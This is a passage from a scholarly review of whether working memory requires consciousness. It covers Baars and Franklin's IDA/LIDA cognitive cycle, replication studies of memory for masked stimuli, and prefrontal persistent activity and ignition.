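3. **Local associations.** The contents of the buffers automatically retrieve related material from two longer-lasting memories. Transient episodic memory holds recent events and fades over hours. Long-term associative memory holds facts and older events.
4. **Competition.** Attention codelets look through the buffers and associations for anything relevant, urgent or insistent. They form coalitions with the codelets that carry the content.
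5. **Broadcast.** One coalition wins, and its content goes to all the codelets. The same content enters transient episodic memory.
6. **Recruitment.** Codelets that can use the content respond.
7. **Goal setting.** Some of these codelets start a plan, unless a suitable one is already running, and fill in its details from the broadcast.
8. **Choice of action.** IDA selects one behaviour, depending on its goals, the situation and how active each candidate is.
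9. **Action.** Codelets carry out the behaviour, which can be external, such as speaking, or internal, such as producing inner speech. At least one codelet monitors the result and tries to make any failure conscious.

Only the content broadcast in step 5 is conscious. Baars and Franklin hypothesise that this broadcast corresponds to phenomenal experience. Franklin and colleagues later claim only that the broadcast is necessary for conscious experience.

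Baars and Franklin conjecture that a full cycle takes at least 200 milliseconds, so five could run end to end in a second. But cycles can overlap, and highly practised actions skip the first five steps, so as many as twenty could run per second. Only one cycle can be conscious at any instant. Baars and colleagues estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, so five to ten could fit in a second. At twenty cycles per second, at least half would therefore have to run without a conscious event.

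### Rehearsing a phone number

In Baars and Franklin's first example, an experimenter shows someone a seven-digit number and asks them to remember it for thirty seconds. The number and the request enter the buffers, where they may cue associations if the number is familiar. The first broadcast makes the number and the request conscious. Codelets respond by setting up a plan, and the person says "yes".

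The person's own "yes" then enters the phonological buffer as a sound. The first broadcast stored the number in transient episodic memory, and the number now comes back as an association. The second broadcast contains the "yes" and an image of the number. This broadcast prompts a plan to rehearse, and an internal action produces the number in inner speech. The person is not yet conscious of this inner speech.

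The inner voice enters the phonological buffer as heard speech would. The third broadcast makes it conscious and prompts the next repetition. The repetition continues for thirty seconds, until a different behaviour in the same plan produces the number aloud. Baars and Franklin list fifteen stages before the process starts to repeat, and only three are conscious.

The example treats each silent repetition of the seven digits as one behaviour followed by one broadcast, and both details are doubtful. Saying seven digits silently takes a second or more, several times the minimum length of a cycle. Baars and colleagues also later wrote that only some of seven rehearsed numbers are conscious at any moment. That fits better with a separate cycle for each digit or small group of digits, with the others remaining unconscious until their own cycle.

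The second problem is that the model routes the number through transient episodic memory, which Franklin and colleagues tentatively locate in the hippocampal system. Amnesic patients with damage to that system can usually repeat a short string of digits normally. The model could accommodate this if the original copy of the number stayed in the buffers long enough for rehearsal to begin, but then the route through transient episodic memory would be unnecessary.

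### Picturing a front door

In the other example, which is about visual imagery, an experimenter asks someone to picture their front door and say which side the doorknob is on. The words enter the buffers and retrieve an image of the door from memory, and this image goes into the visual buffer. The first broadcast makes the question and the image conscious.

Codelets respond with a plan for searching the image and answering. An unconscious internal action focuses on the doorknob, records its position and puts the result back in the buffer. The second broadcast contains the updated image and related information, and it recruits the codelets that compose and speak the answer. The person hears the answer, and the sound becomes conscious through the third broadcast.

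Baars and Franklin say that in this version people become conscious of their response only by hearing themselves give it. Someone who did not want to answer truthfully would need extra cycles to bring the planned response to consciousness first. But the second broadcast already includes the image after the search, so the person presumably knows which side the knob is on before speaking. The claim is more plausible if it applies only to the words of the answer.

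Baars and Franklin encourage readers to try both tasks and pay close attention to their own experience. This can confirm that the inner voice and the image are conscious, but it is much less useful for checking the order of events a fraction of a second apart.

### How the cycle maps onto Baddeley's model

| Baddeley's model | IDA's cycle | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores for sounds and images | Preconscious buffers (step 2) | No |
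| Episodic buffer | Buffers plus retrieved associations (step 3) | No |
| Central executive | Competition through to action (steps 4 to 9) | Only the content broadcast in step 5 |
| Silent rehearsal | The whole cycle, repeated | Intermittently, at each broadcast |

IDA's module called "working memory" covers only the first row.

IDA's buffers correspond roughly to Baddeley's episodic buffer, which would make the episodic buffer preconscious. This is compatible with Baddeley's original claim that material is retrieved from the buffer through conscious awareness, because material leaves IDA's buffers by being broadcast. It is harder to reconcile with the later name "awareness buffer", since most of what IDA's buffers hold at any moment never becomes conscious.

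IDA spreads the central executive's work across six steps and many codelets. No single component is in charge or has to understand the whole situation. This avoids explaining control by a little man in the head, but IDA's designers had to build in a starting set of codelets suited to the job. A human brain would need to acquire its equivalents through evolution and learning.

In this model, the workspace drives working memory by starting the actions that refresh, search and report what the buffers hold. The workspace does not contain working memory, because the buffers are outside it, and the two are not identical, because a phone number can stay in a buffer while the workspace broadcasts something else. A broadcast lasts a fraction of a second, whereas Franklin and colleagues measure the decay of working memory in seconds.

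Baars earlier described the global workspace as itself a kind of working memory, in the computing sense. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, a page on his website, includes his 1988 description of a society of specialists "equipped with a working memory, called a global workspace". In the theatre comparison of Baars (1997), consciousness is only a part of working memory. The 2003 account adds how consciousness affects the rest of working memory.

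The second half of Baars's thesis, that consciousness does not require working memory, depends on what he means by "working memory." People can be conscious of a flash of light without rehearsing or manipulating anything, so consciousness does not require all of working memory. But in IDA every new percept passes through a buffer before it can be broadcast. If such buffers are part of working memory, as they are in Baddeley's model, consciousness depends on working memory too.

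Franklin and colleagues also attribute working memory's small capacity to consciousness rather than to the buffers. They reason that a broadcast must reach many simple processors, which could not handle a long or complex message. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a general limit on consciousness should affect written and spoken digits alike, but some patients can recall about four written digits and only one spoken digit.

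### Does being reportable show that consciousness is needed?

The argument from report is weaker than it first appears, because memory experiments make some of the events reportable by design. Experimenters usually choose stimuli that people can see or hear clearly, and then ask for an answer, which is itself a report. People would therefore be able to report the input and what they recall even if unconscious processes did all the remembering.

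Rehearsal is better evidence, because people can report it even though the experimenter cannot observe it. But the conscious sound of the digits might be a by-product of an unconscious speech routine that repeats them and also sends a copy to the workspace. If so, people would report their rehearsal just as accurately, but blocking the copy would not impair their memory. To show that the conscious event matters, an experiment would have to block it while leaving the speech routine intact.

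Baars and colleagues come closest to a causal argument when they say that people could not do tasks like recall if momentary distractions masked the conscious parts. They may well be right, but a distraction strong enough to keep something out of consciousness can also disrupt unconscious processing, so we could not tell from the failure whether the task needed the conscious or the unconscious processing.

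Baars and Franklin's premise that all the active components of working memory are conscious depends on what "active" means. They accept that people cannot report the details of searching memory, yet searching seems as active as rehearsing. If searching counts as active, the premise is false, and if they exclude it because people cannot report it, the premise is true by definition. They could instead define the active components as the things a person does deliberately, which would leave a narrower claim that is not true by definition.

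Baars and Franklin's model does not require an item to be conscious between entering memory and being recalled, even if consciousness is necessary at both those points. Franklin and colleagues state that the contents of working memory are not conscious before retrieval, and that short periods with no conscious content separate conscious events. A person who stopped rehearsing a number could keep it in a buffer for a few seconds without being conscious of it.

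Carruthers, who identifies working memory with the workspace, could not accept this. Baars and Franklin's model would also be compatible with evidence of brief memory for unseen stimuli, since the buffers could hold them. The model would be harder to defend if people could deliberately rehearse or rearrange something they had never consciously perceived.

The model makes a stronger prediction about longer intervals, which is that people should not be able to recall an event the next day if they were never conscious of it. In the model, only broadcast content enters transient episodic memory, and Franklin and colleagues hold that new facts and events can reach long-term declarative memory only from there. Baars and colleagues wrote in 2013 that six decades of research on subliminal vision had produced surprisingly little proof of robust unconscious learning. Their assessment is consistent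 with the prediction, but it concerns learning rather than the few seconds for which working memory holds a number.

Practice creates a further difficulty. Baars and colleagues describe a task in which people searched for a sound. With practice, they improved, and activity declined in many areas of the cortex, though not in the primary auditory cortex. Baars and Franklin explain such changes by letting automatic actions skip the first five steps of the cycle, including the broadcast. But most adults have years of practice at repeating digits silently. After the first repetition, the plan is in place with its details filled in, so IDA should be able to run the next repetition automatically. If people can do the same, they could keep a number in working memory by rehearsing it unconsciously, contrary to Baars's thesis. Baars and Franklin's example avoids this conclusion only because it gives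 every repetition a new broadcast.

### LIDA and what researchers have tested

Franklin's group developed IDA into LIDA, a broader model of the mind that can learn from each broadcast. *mind according to lida* distinguishes the preconscious "workspace", which holds the model's current picture of its situation, from the "global workspace", where the competition for consciousness takes place. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) likens the building of that picture to working memory in older models and calls the global workspace more general.

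*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) adapts the cognitive cycle to agents built from language models. It puts short-term memory, new input and retrieved memories into the global workspace before the agent generates and selects a thought. In LIDA, most of that material would still be preconscious at that stage.

The group also revised its estimate of how long a cognitive cycle takes. In 2005, Franklin and colleagues proposed about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, raised this to between 260 and 390. They estimated that perception takes 80 to 100 milliseconds, that the broadcast starts 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus, and that choosing an action takes another 60 to 110. The last two ranges add up to the length of the cycle. By these estimates, a cycle of the length proposed in 2005 would be over by the time its broadcast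 began. *Embodied Intelligence*, a 2022 paper on LIDA, gives a wider range of 200 to 500 milliseconds.

The estimate for the broadcast came mainly from experiments that compared brain activity when people did and did not consciously perceive a stimulus. One study recorded from electrodes inside the brain while people viewed masked words, and put conscious processing at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Madl and colleagues used only the start of each range because they assumed later activity included choosing a response. They warn that the experiments used very simple stimuli and mostly involved no recall, and that tasks requiring memory can take much longer. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how long one cycle of rehearsal takes.

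Madl and colleagues then built two LIDA agents and compared them with people. One agent pressed a button when a light turned green. It took 283 milliseconds on average over 30 trials, compared with about 200 for people after subtracting the time to move the hand. They suggest that people are faster because they anticipate the light. But they had set the agent's attention codelets to run every 200 milliseconds and its action selection every 110, in line with their estimates for people. The agent's roughly human reaction time is therefore weak evidence that the underlying steps are correct.

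The other agent simulated an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport. A line jumped through twelve positions on a screen, and people adjusted its speed until they saw all twelve lines at once, with no movement. On average, they stopped at 95.5 milliseconds per full cycle when they started slow and sped the display up, and at 81.4 milliseconds when they started fast and slowed it down. The agent's threshold was 96 milliseconds in both directions. In a second version of the display, people's averages were 86.2 and 70.7 milliseconds, and the agent's threshold was 84 in both directions.

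This result counts against an older theory in which consciousness consists of separate moments with no shared content. That theory predicts that one threshold is half the other. LIDA does not make this prediction, because important percepts can persist from one conscious moment into the next. The same mechanism could keep a remembered digit conscious over several broadcasts, so it would seem continuously present to the person remembering it. But neither agent had to remember anything over a delay, and both left out episodic memory, so the simulations did not test whether broadcasts drive working memory.

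Baars and colleagues offer some evidence from electrodes on the brain of a patient with epilepsy, who heard a word and repeated it after a delay. Both hearing and repeating the word produced bursts of synchronised activity in Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech. Baars and colleagues suggest that a broadcast from the auditory cortex prepared the speech areas and started activity there that lasted for several seconds. They call this account sketchy because the recordings show only two snapshots. An ordinary connection between hearing and speech areas could also produce the pattern without a broadcast to the rest of the brain.

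They also concede that testable predictions are difficult to derive from models as large as LIDA, which *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation* describes as only partially computational. *Papers*, the publication list of Franklin's research group, CCRG, includes a 2013 paper on spatial working memory, but no title from 2006 to 2023 mentions rehearsing words or digits.

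Simulating rehearsal would be informative because the existing estimates do not obviously produce a limit of seven digits. If each cycle refreshed one digit and took 260 to 390 milliseconds, refreshing all seven would take 1.8 to 2.7 seconds. If digits lasted about ten seconds without rehearsal, like the inwardly spoken word in Baars's example, a person could refresh at least 25 before the first one faded, even without overlapping cycles. Something other than fading and the time between broadcasts would then have to explain why people remember so few.

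## Experiments on remembering stimuli reported as unseen

The buffers in Baars and Franklin's model could hold an unseen stimulus for a few seconds, but Carruthers would deny that the stimulus was in working memory. Psychologists have tested whether people can retain unseen stimuli by flashing something so briefly that people deny having seen it, then asking about it several seconds later. In many of these experiments people answer better than chance, though often only slightly. Researchers disagree about whether those people were really unaware of the stimulus, and about whether what they retained counts as working memory.

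### Hiding a stimulus and measuring awareness

Experimenters usually hide a stimulus by masking it. They show a faint shape for about a sixtieth of a second, immediately followed by a stronger pattern, the mask, in the same place or around it. With the right mask strength, people see the shape on some trials and only the mask on others, although the display is the same each time. Another method, continuous flash suppression, can hide a picture for longer. Experimenters show the picture to one eye and coloured patterns that change about ten times a second to the other, and people usually see only the patterns.

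At the end of each trial, people rate how clearly they saw the stimulus. On the widely used Perceptual Awareness Scale, 1 means no experience of the stimulus, 2 a brief glimpse, 3 an almost clear experience and 4 a clear one. Trials rated 1 count as unseen. The rating depends on what the person experienced and on how much they think they need to experience before choosing 2, so a cautious person may rate a faint impression as 1.

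Detection sensitivity, or d′, is meant to separate these two influences. The experimenter leaves the stimulus out on some trials. As in the formula for K, H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, here the proportions of stimulus trials and blank trials on which a person reports seeing something:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Someone who reports seeing something equally often whether the stimulus is present or absent has a d′ of 0.

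Suppose one person reports seeing something on 69 per cent of stimulus trials and 31 per cent of blank ones. Their d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A more cautious person, who reports seeing something on 31 per cent of stimulus trials and 7 per cent of blank ones, has a d′ of about −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. They are equally good at detecting the stimulus, but the first person calls it unseen on 31 per cent of stimulus trials and the second on 69 per cent. The first person may therefore have called the stimulus seen on some of the trials that the second called unseen.

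### The 2011 experiment and attempts to repeat it

In *Working memory without consciousness*, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011) presented their experiment as the first to study working memory for unconscious information. A patch of stripes appeared for 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Two seconds later a clearly visible patch appeared, with its stripes turned 30 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. Participants said which way the stripes had turned, then rated the visibility of the first patch. They did better than chance even on trials where they reported not seeing the first patch. The result held in three further experiments, some of which had delays of up to five seconds, visible distractors or two patches to remember.

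The original experiment tested only seven people, who averaged 58 per cent accuracy on unseen trials, according to *Is there evidence for non-conscious processing in working memory?*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh (Taglialatela Scafati, 2018). The thesis reports four close replications, three with 22 participants and one with 12. In the replications, accuracy on unseen trials was between 50 and 54 per cent and never differed reliably from chance.

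These null results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the masks often failed to hide the patch. In the version that Soto's group confirmed as an exact match, people gave the lowest rating on only about six of the trials that contained a patch, too few for a useful estimate of accuracy. Even the most precise of the four results, an average of 50 per cent, does not quite rule out a true accuracy of 55 per cent. But the thesis also includes two experiments in which the masking worked well. People tried to remember which of four playing cards had briefly been red, and on unseen trials they were at chance after every delay from half a second to five seconds. They were also mostly at chance in nine further experiments, in which the instructions did not mention the hidden card and people just guessed which card would win.

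*Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Franco-Martínez, Rey-Sáez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger replication. Soto co-wrote it with colleagues including David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo, who had criticised research on unconscious cognition. It was a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. Nineteen laboratories tested 531 people, each of whom did 720 trials over two sessions.

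People were right on 55 per cent of the unseen trials that contained a patch, as we would expect if they knew the answer on ten trials in every hundred and guessed on the other ninety. So the effect that Soto and colleagues reported is real, though the new estimate is smaller than the original.

The second is a correlation of .228 between people's accuracy on unseen trials and their d′. People who were better at detecting the patch also remembered it slightly better when they reported not seeing it. Differences in sensitivity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, but we would expect this kind of correlation if some unseen trials involved a faint conscious impression. It could also arise if a stronger signal in the brain improved detection and unconscious memory separately.

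The third result comes from a regression line that predicts each person's accuracy from their d′. At a d′ of zero, the predicted accuracy is .521, which is reliably above chance. This appears to show that people who could not detect the patch at all would still remember something about it.

Random error in measuring d′ could produce this result artificially, because it flattens the regression line and so raises the end where d′ is zero. If the regression is an ordinary straight-line one, the line passes through the point for average d′ and average accuracy, which is 55 per cent, and falls by 2.9 percentage points as d′ drops to zero. It would have to fall by 5 points to reach chance. Error would therefore have to make the line about 40 per cent too flat, which would mean that the reliability of d′ was only about 0.6, where 1 means no random error. The Registered Report describes the reliability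 of its measures as excellent, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even an accurate intercept does not prove that unconscious memory is a separate process. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* shows that comparing people's performance with their awareness generally cannot rule out a single process behind both. For example, the same trace might be strong enough to influence a choice between two answers but too weak to make someone report seeing a patch.

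FORRT's *Working memory without consciousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome of the Registered Report as "mixed". The entry quotes all three results but gives no reason for the label. The reason is probably that the replication confirmed the above-chance accuracy but also found that accuracy rises with the ability to detect the patch, which leaves doubt about whether the memory was unconscious.

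### Were some of the unseen trials really seen?

The main objection to these experiments is that people mislabel some seen trials as unseen. A small share would be enough. Suppose people answer correctly on 90 per cent of mislabelled trials and 50 per cent of the rest. If m is the share of unseen trials that are mislabelled, an overall accuracy of 55 per cent requires

0.9m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.55

so m = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. One mislabelled trial in eight would produce the whole effect in the Registered Report. If the mislabelled trials were only faint glimpses that people answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, the share would have to be one in four.

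Participants must have mislabelled some trials by pressing the wrong button, but Persuh and colleagues are more concerned about cautious ratings. They note that participants in the 2011 experiments reported seeing the patch on roughly half the trials, so a slightly stricter standard for "seen" could have moved many faint impressions into the lowest category. Soto's group reported d′ as a check, but calculated it only from trials with a rating of 1, so it was still affected by how cautiously participants rated what they saw.

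Soto and Silvanto (2016) replied in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?* that some experiments had met the stricter standard of a d′ near zero. In one of these, Pan and colleagues asked people to remember a masked face that they could not detect. A second face then gradually became visible through continuous flash suppression, and people noticed it sooner if it matched the first, but only when they had been trying to remember the first face. Persuh and colleagues accept that some kind of memory was involved but point out that nobody had to do anything with the remembered face, so the experiment may have shown only that the face influenced later perception.

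Selecting people or trials because their measured d′ was near zero introduces a different error. Some people score near zero by bad luck even though they can detect the stimulus slightly, so they will tend to do better than chance on a second test, such as the memory task. Shanks has argued that this effect, regression to the mean, explains some apparent cases of unconscious cognition. It does not affect the regression analysis in the Registered Report in the same way, because that analysis includes people with all levels of sensitivity.

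*Unmasking Unconscious Working Memory using a Bias-Free Face Ensemble Paradigm* tries to avoid cautious ratings by using a forced choice, in which people must say which of two intervals contained the target, so reluctance to report it cannot lower their score. Participants could not detect the relevant feature of a group of emotional faces, but they could discriminate it above chance after a delay with distractors. This is better evidence than a rating alone. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026) also found above-chance memory for patches that people rated as unseen, in an experiment that recorded brain activity during the delay.

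Samaha (2015) acknowledges in *How best to study the function of consciousness?* that complete unawareness is hard to prove with any test. Researchers can instead compare stimuli that people discriminate equally well but with different levels of confidence. Persuh and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Samaha's group, in which greater confidence did not improve memory. If confidence is a good measure of awareness, this is evidence that more awareness does not always mean better memory. The experiment does not show whether people need a minimal amount of awareness to remember anything.

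### Locating a square after four seconds

Even if the ratings are accurate, people might be remembering something conscious. In *Can working memory be non-conscious?* (2016), Stein, Kaiser and Hesselmann argue that unconscious perception followed by ordinary conscious memory could explain the results. A flash that someone did not see can still influence a guess about it. If the person guesses straight away and keeps the guess in mind, the memory is conscious throughout the delay.

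*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), by Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and others, tests both objections in the most detail. A faint grey square appeared for 17 milliseconds in one of 20 positions around a circle, and masks then surrounded all 20 positions. The experimenters adjusted the masks for each person, aiming for roughly equal numbers of seen and unseen trials. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, a different letter appeared in each position, and the person named the letter where the square had been, guessing if necessary. The letters changed places from trial to trial, so people could not prepare the spoken answer in advance, although they could still decide on a position early.

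The 17 participants chose the exact position on 69.1 per cent of seen trials and 22.4 per cent of unseen trials. Guessing among the 20 positions would be right 5 per cent of the time. After the full four-second delay, participants were still right on 21.1 per cent of unseen trials. A visible square shown as a distraction during the delay made no reliable difference.

Mislabelling would have to be much more common to explain this result. About 27 per cent of the unseen trials would have to be mislabelled if people were right on 69.1 per cent of those trials and 5 per cent of the rest. Wrong button presses could hardly account for that many, but people's caution about reporting a stimulus as "seen" still might.

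Accuracy on unseen trials was also unrelated to d′. However, a sample of 17 could easily miss a correlation as small as the .228 in the Registered Report, so the two studies do not really conflict on this point.

In a second experiment, 21 people first read one or five digits, which they had to remember while doing the task with the square. They chose the exact position on 25.6 per cent of unseen trials. Neither the extra digits nor a four-second delay reduced how often they answered within two positions of the square. Remembering five digits made their answers less precise on unseen trials, but not on seen trials. This suggests that the digits and the unseen square compete for some shared resource, which would count against a completely separate unconscious store. But the digits came before the square, so they may have affected how precisely people registered its position rather than how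 well they retained it.

### Brain activity on unseen trials

In the first experiment, the researchers also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Thirteen participants gave usable recordings. To find a signature of conscious perception, the researchers had them do another version of the task in which they only rated the square's visibility, without having to remember its position.

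In this version, seeing the square weakened brain rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds after the flash. When people also had to remember the square, the weakening lasted throughout the delay. It did not appear on unseen trials, even when people chose the right position. Apart from one brief difference, recordings from those trials resembled recordings from trials with no square. If the correct answers had come from trials where people saw the square but reported it as unseen, or from guesses they consciously kept in mind, at least some weakening should have appeared.

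The researchers also trained a decoder, a program that learns to classify trials from patterns of brain activity. A decoder trained to distinguish seen from unseen trials when people only had to look could also distinguish them when people had to remember. Training on the memory task and testing on the looking task also worked, but in both directions the decoder succeeded for only about the first second. Decoders trained on activity from later in the delay did not detect the activity that accompanied conscious perception in the looking task.

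These results are mixed evidence for the identity view, which requires the signs of conscious access to last through the delay. The weakened rhythms lasted, but the pattern the decoder had learned from conscious perception did not.

The results were less clear when the researchers used the decoder to compare correct and incorrect unseen trials. It was briefly above chance at about half a second and again at about 1.6 seconds. In the reviews published with *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, one reviewer asked why this overlap with seen trials should not count as a sign of consciousness. The researchers then trained decoders on the rhythms alone. The decoder for 8 to 12 cycles per second distinguished seen from unseen trials in both tasks, but not correct from incorrect unseen trials. The decoder for faster rhythms also failed to distinguish correct from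 incorrect unseen trials, though this is less informative because it was not very good at recognising seen trials either.

The recordings also provide evidence against early guessing. On seen trials, the researchers could detect for much of the delay which position a person was going to choose, but on unseen trials they could detect this only around the time of the response. They could detect the unseen square's position for about half a second after the flash. The signal then disappeared, which they explain by dormant storage in synapses.

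These arguments depend heavily on a null result from only 13 people with about 57 unseen trials each. The reviewer suggested that a remembered decision might have a different signature from a remembered stimulus, in which case the researchers could have missed the decision's signature. The researchers accept that they may have overlooked weak activity on unseen trials.

Persuh and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the accurate answers. A hidden square can change how its mask looks, for example by making it seem brighter, so someone could truthfully report no square while consciously noticing which mask looked odd. But a person who kept that position consciously in mind should also have shown the lasting change in brain rhythms. The recordings are therefore evidence against this explanation too, though the sample was small.

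### What people can do with an unseen item

Persuh and colleagues report two arguments that the memory might not be working memory, even if it is unconscious. Carruthers suggests that attention might strengthen the processing of an unseen stimulus without bringing it into working memory, so that the stimulus merely primes the later answer. The philosopher Jesse Prinz points out that performance in the 2011 experiments did not decline over five seconds, whereas working memory supposedly begins to decay after about four. People might therefore have been using a different, more fragile visual store.

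In *The conjunction of non-consciously perceived object identity and spatial position*, the psychologists Fredrik Bergström and Johan Eriksson looked for priming in response times. They reasoned that priming should speed up answers only when the test item repeats the hidden one, while working memory should also speed up correct rejections of a different item. In two experiments, people did not recognise repeated items faster on unseen trials, which counts against priming. They rejected different items faster in one experiment but tended to be slower in the other, so the response times were not convincing evidence for working memory either.

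Remembering several items in order is a more demanding test. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) flashed two squares one after the other and asked 38 people to report both positions in order after 2.5 seconds. When people had seen neither square, their answers were within two positions of the first on 52.5 per cent of trials and of the second on 49.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. If people had remembered the positions but not the order, they should often have swapped them. But their answers were within two positions of the wrong square on only 32.5 and 29.4 per cent of trials, which was not reliably above chance.

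This makes it harder to dismiss the memory as a general tendency to choose places where something had flashed. It is also relevant to Cowan's suggestion that the limit of about four might apply to links between items and their places in a list, because people in this experiment apparently formed two such links without reporting that they had seen either item.

If unseen trials were a mixture of guesses and ordinary glimpses that people had mislabelled, the answers left after allowing for guesses should have been as precise as those on trials rated as glimpsed. They were less precise, so people were using weaker information than they had on glimpsed trials, though they might still have been faintly conscious of it.

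Working memory also has to separate relevant from irrelevant items. In *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2022) first showed 32 people a visible circle or diamond to indicate which shape was relevant on that trial. Both shapes then appeared in different places, hidden by continuous flash suppression. After 5 to 15 seconds, a pointer indicated one place, and people said whether the relevant shape had been there.

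On unseen trials, people said "yes" 7.3 percentage points more often when the pointer indicated the relevant shape than when it indicated the other one. So people could make some use of the instruction even with shapes they did not report seeing. But this small effect could have come from mislabelled trials. When people saw the shapes clearly, the overall rate of correct "yes" answers was 93.6 points higher than the rate of mistaken ones, so the effect would appear if only about 8 per cent of the unseen trials were in fact clearly seen. When a second experiment hid the initial instruction as well, people could no longer use it.

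In a third experiment, Pedale and colleagues used brain scans to examine what people retained during the delay. When people saw the shapes, they maintained only the relevant one. When they did not see them, both shapes left traces during the delay, and these traces differed by relevance only once the pointer appeared. People therefore seem able to recognise which unseen item matters when they answer, without favouring it beforehand. Trials mislabelled as unseen do not easily explain the trace of the irrelevant shape, because people dropped that shape when they saw it.

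Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, likewise found that unseen stimuli activated the prefrontal cortex but did not cause a selective shift of attention. Prefrontal activity alone might suggest that people were controlling an unconscious memory just as they control a conscious one. Bergström and Eriksson's earlier *Maintenance of non-consciously presented information engages the prefrontal cortex* used scans to challenge the neuronal workspace theory's prediction that working memory plays no part in processing unseen items. In a later study by the same two researchers, which Persuh and colleagues describe, activity during the delay revealed whether a hidden object had appeared. Yet participants' memory for the objects was no better than chance in the scanner, so people may be unable to use a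 trace that is present in the brain.

CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work* (2019) reports that people can briefly store information unconsciously but cannot manipulate it that way, so mental manipulation seems to be a further limit. Carruthers and Dehaene can both accept that result, but they would still need to explain how people retain the order of unseen items.

### Learning over longer intervals and across gaps

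Experiments by Clive Rosenthal and colleagues, which Persuh and colleagues discuss, provide some evidence against Baars and Franklin's prediction that lasting memories require consciousness of the original event. People repeatedly viewed a sequence of locations that the experimenters hid from awareness, and 20 minutes later they tried to distinguish it from new sequences. Their answers were at chance, but their confidence ratings showed that they had learned something. Persuh and colleagues suggest that repetition might have produced this learning without working memory. The learning would still be a problem for Baars and Franklin if it depended on the hippocampal system, where Franklin and colleagues tentatively locate their store for conscious events. Recognition in these experiments was associated with hippocampal activity.

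Earlier research on conditioning seemed to show that people need awareness to learn across even a short gap between stimuli. In eyeblink conditioning, a sound comes before a puff of air to the eye, and people learn to blink at the sound. In delay conditioning, the sound continues until the puff. In trace conditioning, it stops shortly before the puff, so the brain has to retain something during the silence. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that people learned in trace conditioning only if they could later answer questions about how the sound and the puff were related, but learned in delay conditioning whether or not they could.

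Critics, including Peter Lovibond and Shanks, argued that a questionnaire after the experiment can miss what people noticed during it. Some people who seemed unaware may have known about the relationship but forgotten it, or been too unsure to mention it. Later experiments by Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues also linked delay conditioning to awareness, which weakens the case that the gap makes awareness necessary.

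Conditioning experiments also measure a different kind of awareness from the experiments with masks. Participants hear the sound clearly, and researchers test whether they know that it predicts the puff. Even if trace conditioning requires that knowledge, people might not need to stay conscious of the sound during the gap, because they could notice the relationship when the puff arrives.

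## Prefrontal activity when a stimulus enters memory and consciousness

Brain recordings can help show whether a stimulus becomes conscious and enters working memory by the same process. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is the obvious place to look, because memory researchers and workspace theorists both gave it a central role. They did so largely because its neurons can keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

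### From persistent firing to ignition

In the 1930s, the psychologist Carlyle Jacobsen found that monkeys with damage to both prefrontal lobes could no longer remember, even for a few seconds, where he had hidden food. In 1971, Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander recorded from single neurons in this region while monkeys did a similar task. Some neurons fired faster than usual throughout the delay before the monkey could reach for the food.

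This firing might have reflected the monkey's expectation of food rather than its memory of the place. In 1989, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic ruled that out for many neurons. Their monkeys stared at a central point while a spot flashed in one of eight places around it. After a delay of up to six seconds, the monkeys had to look where the spot had been. Many neurons fired through the delay only when the spot had been in certain places. This persistent activity became the standard explanation of working memory, which holds that an item stays in memory for as long as the neurons that represent it keep firing.

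Neurons can keep firing without a stimulus if they excite one another strongly enough. Activity from a weak input dies away because the neurons lose it faster than their neighbours replace it, but a strong enough input starts activity that sustains itself. This feedback can explain both why a memory lasts and why it begins abruptly. Dehaene and Changeux used self-exciting groups of neurons to model delayed-response tasks in 1989, and in 1998 they published a neuronal model of the global workspace. *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (Dehaene, 2026) presents ignition as a key prediction of the theory and describes conscious access as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like water freezing.

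Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, point out how similar models of memory and consciousness are. In one model of working memory, the network must respond differently to the letter X if the previous letter was A. The A activates a prefrontal unit, which stays active through the delay and biases the competition between responses when the X appears. In a model of conscious access by Dehaene's group, feedback sustains the first of two stimuli long enough to block the second. Maia and Cleeremans propose that memory, attention and consciousness all depend on this kind of competition, biased by whatever the prefrontal cortex is maintaining. But they note that the model of conscious access lacks a sustained prefrontal bias. The two models share competition and feedback, neither of which is specific to memory or consciousness.

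According to Dehaene, ignition should occur at least briefly whenever someone consciously perceives something, even without a task. The same active state can then continue for as long as the person needs it, extending conscious access into working memory. In the experiment with the faint grey square, where a decoder worked across the looking and memory tasks, recordings from seen and unseen trials suddenly diverged at about 300 milliseconds in both tasks.

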